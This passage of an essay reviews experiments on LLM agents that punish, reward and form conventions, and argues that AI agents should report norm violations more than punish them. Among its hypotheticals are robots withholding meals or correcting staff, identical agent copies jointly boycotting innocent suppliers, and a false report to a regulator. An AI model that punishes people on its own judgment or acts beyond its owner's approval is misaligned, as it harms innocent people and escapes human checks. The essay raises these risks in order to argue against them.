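| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The best model, Llama, contributed as much as people did while hardly ever punishing. Rewards also leave the group with more tokens, since a reward moves a token between members while a punishment destroys four. But Llama's groups contained almost no free riders, so the result doesn't show that rewards would work against determined ones. Several models trained to reason at length, such as o1-mini, often contributed little or nothing. All these models are old by 2026 standards.

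In other experiments, models punished far more often overall than people did. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 AI agents with 1,017 people. Both groups watched someone divide 30 points and could pay to wipe out that person's earnings. People punished more as the division became less equal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14 and stayed high for less equal splits, and the price generally affected them less. Asking the agents to rate their emotions made them punish more.

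The difference probably arises because Liu and colleagues' agents could only punish or accept, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents could also give rewards and would meet the same players again. An agent quoted in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) declined to punish because punishment might start a cycle of retaliation. So a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence that it will show restraint in another.

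Punishment by language models may not improve behaviour. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that adding a punishment stage to a contribution game lowered final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among agents running on six sizes of the small open model Qwen 2.5. In people, adding a punishment stage to a similar game raises final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Agents running on three of the model sizes tended to punish the most generous members, though this pattern was unstable.

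Groups of models can also develop conventions that nobody designed. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of 24. Each agent picked a letter, and both gained points if they matched. The agents didn't know they belonged to a group, but every group came to use a single letter. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents at first picked each about equally often. But they reacted differently to the same history when the letters were swapped, so by their third meeting they favoured M, a bias that testing one agent by itself would have missed.

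Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter, though one model abandoned its weaker letter without any such pressure. These were conventions rather than norms because no agent punished another for using the wrong letter. Tray robots that had drifted into a shared habit could turn it into a norm by correcting staff who departed from it.

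### Objections to machine enforcers

Even an accurate enforcer can punish mostly innocent people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suppliers break the law, and a model detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would punish 18 guilty suppliers and 49 innocent ones.

Wrongly punishing someone is much more damaging when the enforcers are copies of one model. If 20 buyers judge an honest supplier independently, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, the supplier loses one customer on average and rarely more than three. If all 20 use the same model and see the same evidence, the supplier usually loses nobody, but one time in 20 it loses every customer. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents punished a selfish player every time until the researchers gave them different personalities. A boycott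 by a thousand such agents may reflect one developer's training, even though it looks like broad public disapproval.

Another problem is the power that enforcement would give AI systems over people. A resident can ignore a colleague's cold look, but not a robot that stops bringing lunch. People usually give something up when they punish others, which restrains them, while a robot loses nothing by withholding a meal. Owners could also use enforcement for their own ends. In one case from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a supplier seeking a contract with a retailer offers to make a false report about the retailer's competitor to a regulator. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes a scenario of implicit social scoring by interacting agents in the welfare system.

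Finally, nobody has given these agents the right to judge. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay does not regard them as citizens and opposes having them pressure business partners over party politics. It proposes that they enforce the rulings of democratically grounded institutions. This helps to settle whose norms they enforce, but the essay also says that democracy depends on people refusing illegitimate orders, such as a government's demand that private employers fire its critics. Agents that automatically enforced every official ruling would remove that protection.

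### Reporting, refusing and punishing

These objections apply much less to an agent that reports a violation to its owner than to one that punishes the violator. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) provides the closest comparison of these roles. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents traded three goods for 200 rounds, and any of them could cheat by taking goods and delivering nothing. From round 51, the researchers added programmed cheats, 16 by the end. The table shows how well the honest agents did.

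| What agents could do besides trade and talk | Total score |
|---|---|
| Use a neutral mediator to carry out a trade | 1,556 |
| Cut ties with cheats, and see reputation scores | 1,352 |
| Nothing more | 1,209 |
| See reputation scores only | 1,105 |
| File complaints with a court, for a fee | 852 |
| Pay to punish others | 685 |

Cutting ties helped, and its advantage grew as more programmed cheats arrived. Agents that could punish others at a loss to themselves did worst. Ng and Shen's explanation is that these agents left the punishing to one another, but that alone would not put them so far below agents that couldn't punish. They were also well behind in the first 50 rounds, before any of the programmed cheats arrived. Each condition was run only once, so the exact ranking of the conditions could be partly luck.

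The evidence for reporting is mixed. Reputation scores alone did not help these traders. In Cross and colleagues' simulations, gossip raised contributions to a common pool, and letting agents vote to exclude someone raised them further, as in an earlier experiment with people. However, the researchers had added components to the agents until the agents reproduced such results. The main reason to prefer reporting is that a person can check a report before anyone suffers because of it.

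The tray robot should therefore tell the nurse in charge if it sees someone repeatedly walk in on residents. It shouldn't log every unfolded napkin, because staff would soon feel spied on. It can refuse to help with a violation, for example by not opening a door for a visitor who hasn't knocked, but it should never scold residents or withhold meals. Punishment has worked in games designed around it, but results with language models are too poor to justify it here.

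A buying agent can go a little further in enforcing norms. It should tell the manager what it has found about the caterer's wages and suggest another supplier. It could switch by itself if a court had ruled against the caterer and the manager had approved switching in such cases in advance. The mediator's success also suggests that the agent should prevent violations where possible, for instance by withholding payment until the caterer proves it has paid its staff. If one model does the buying for most homes in a region, each manager should decide separately whether to drop a supplier, so that a single mistake by the model can't ruin an honest business.
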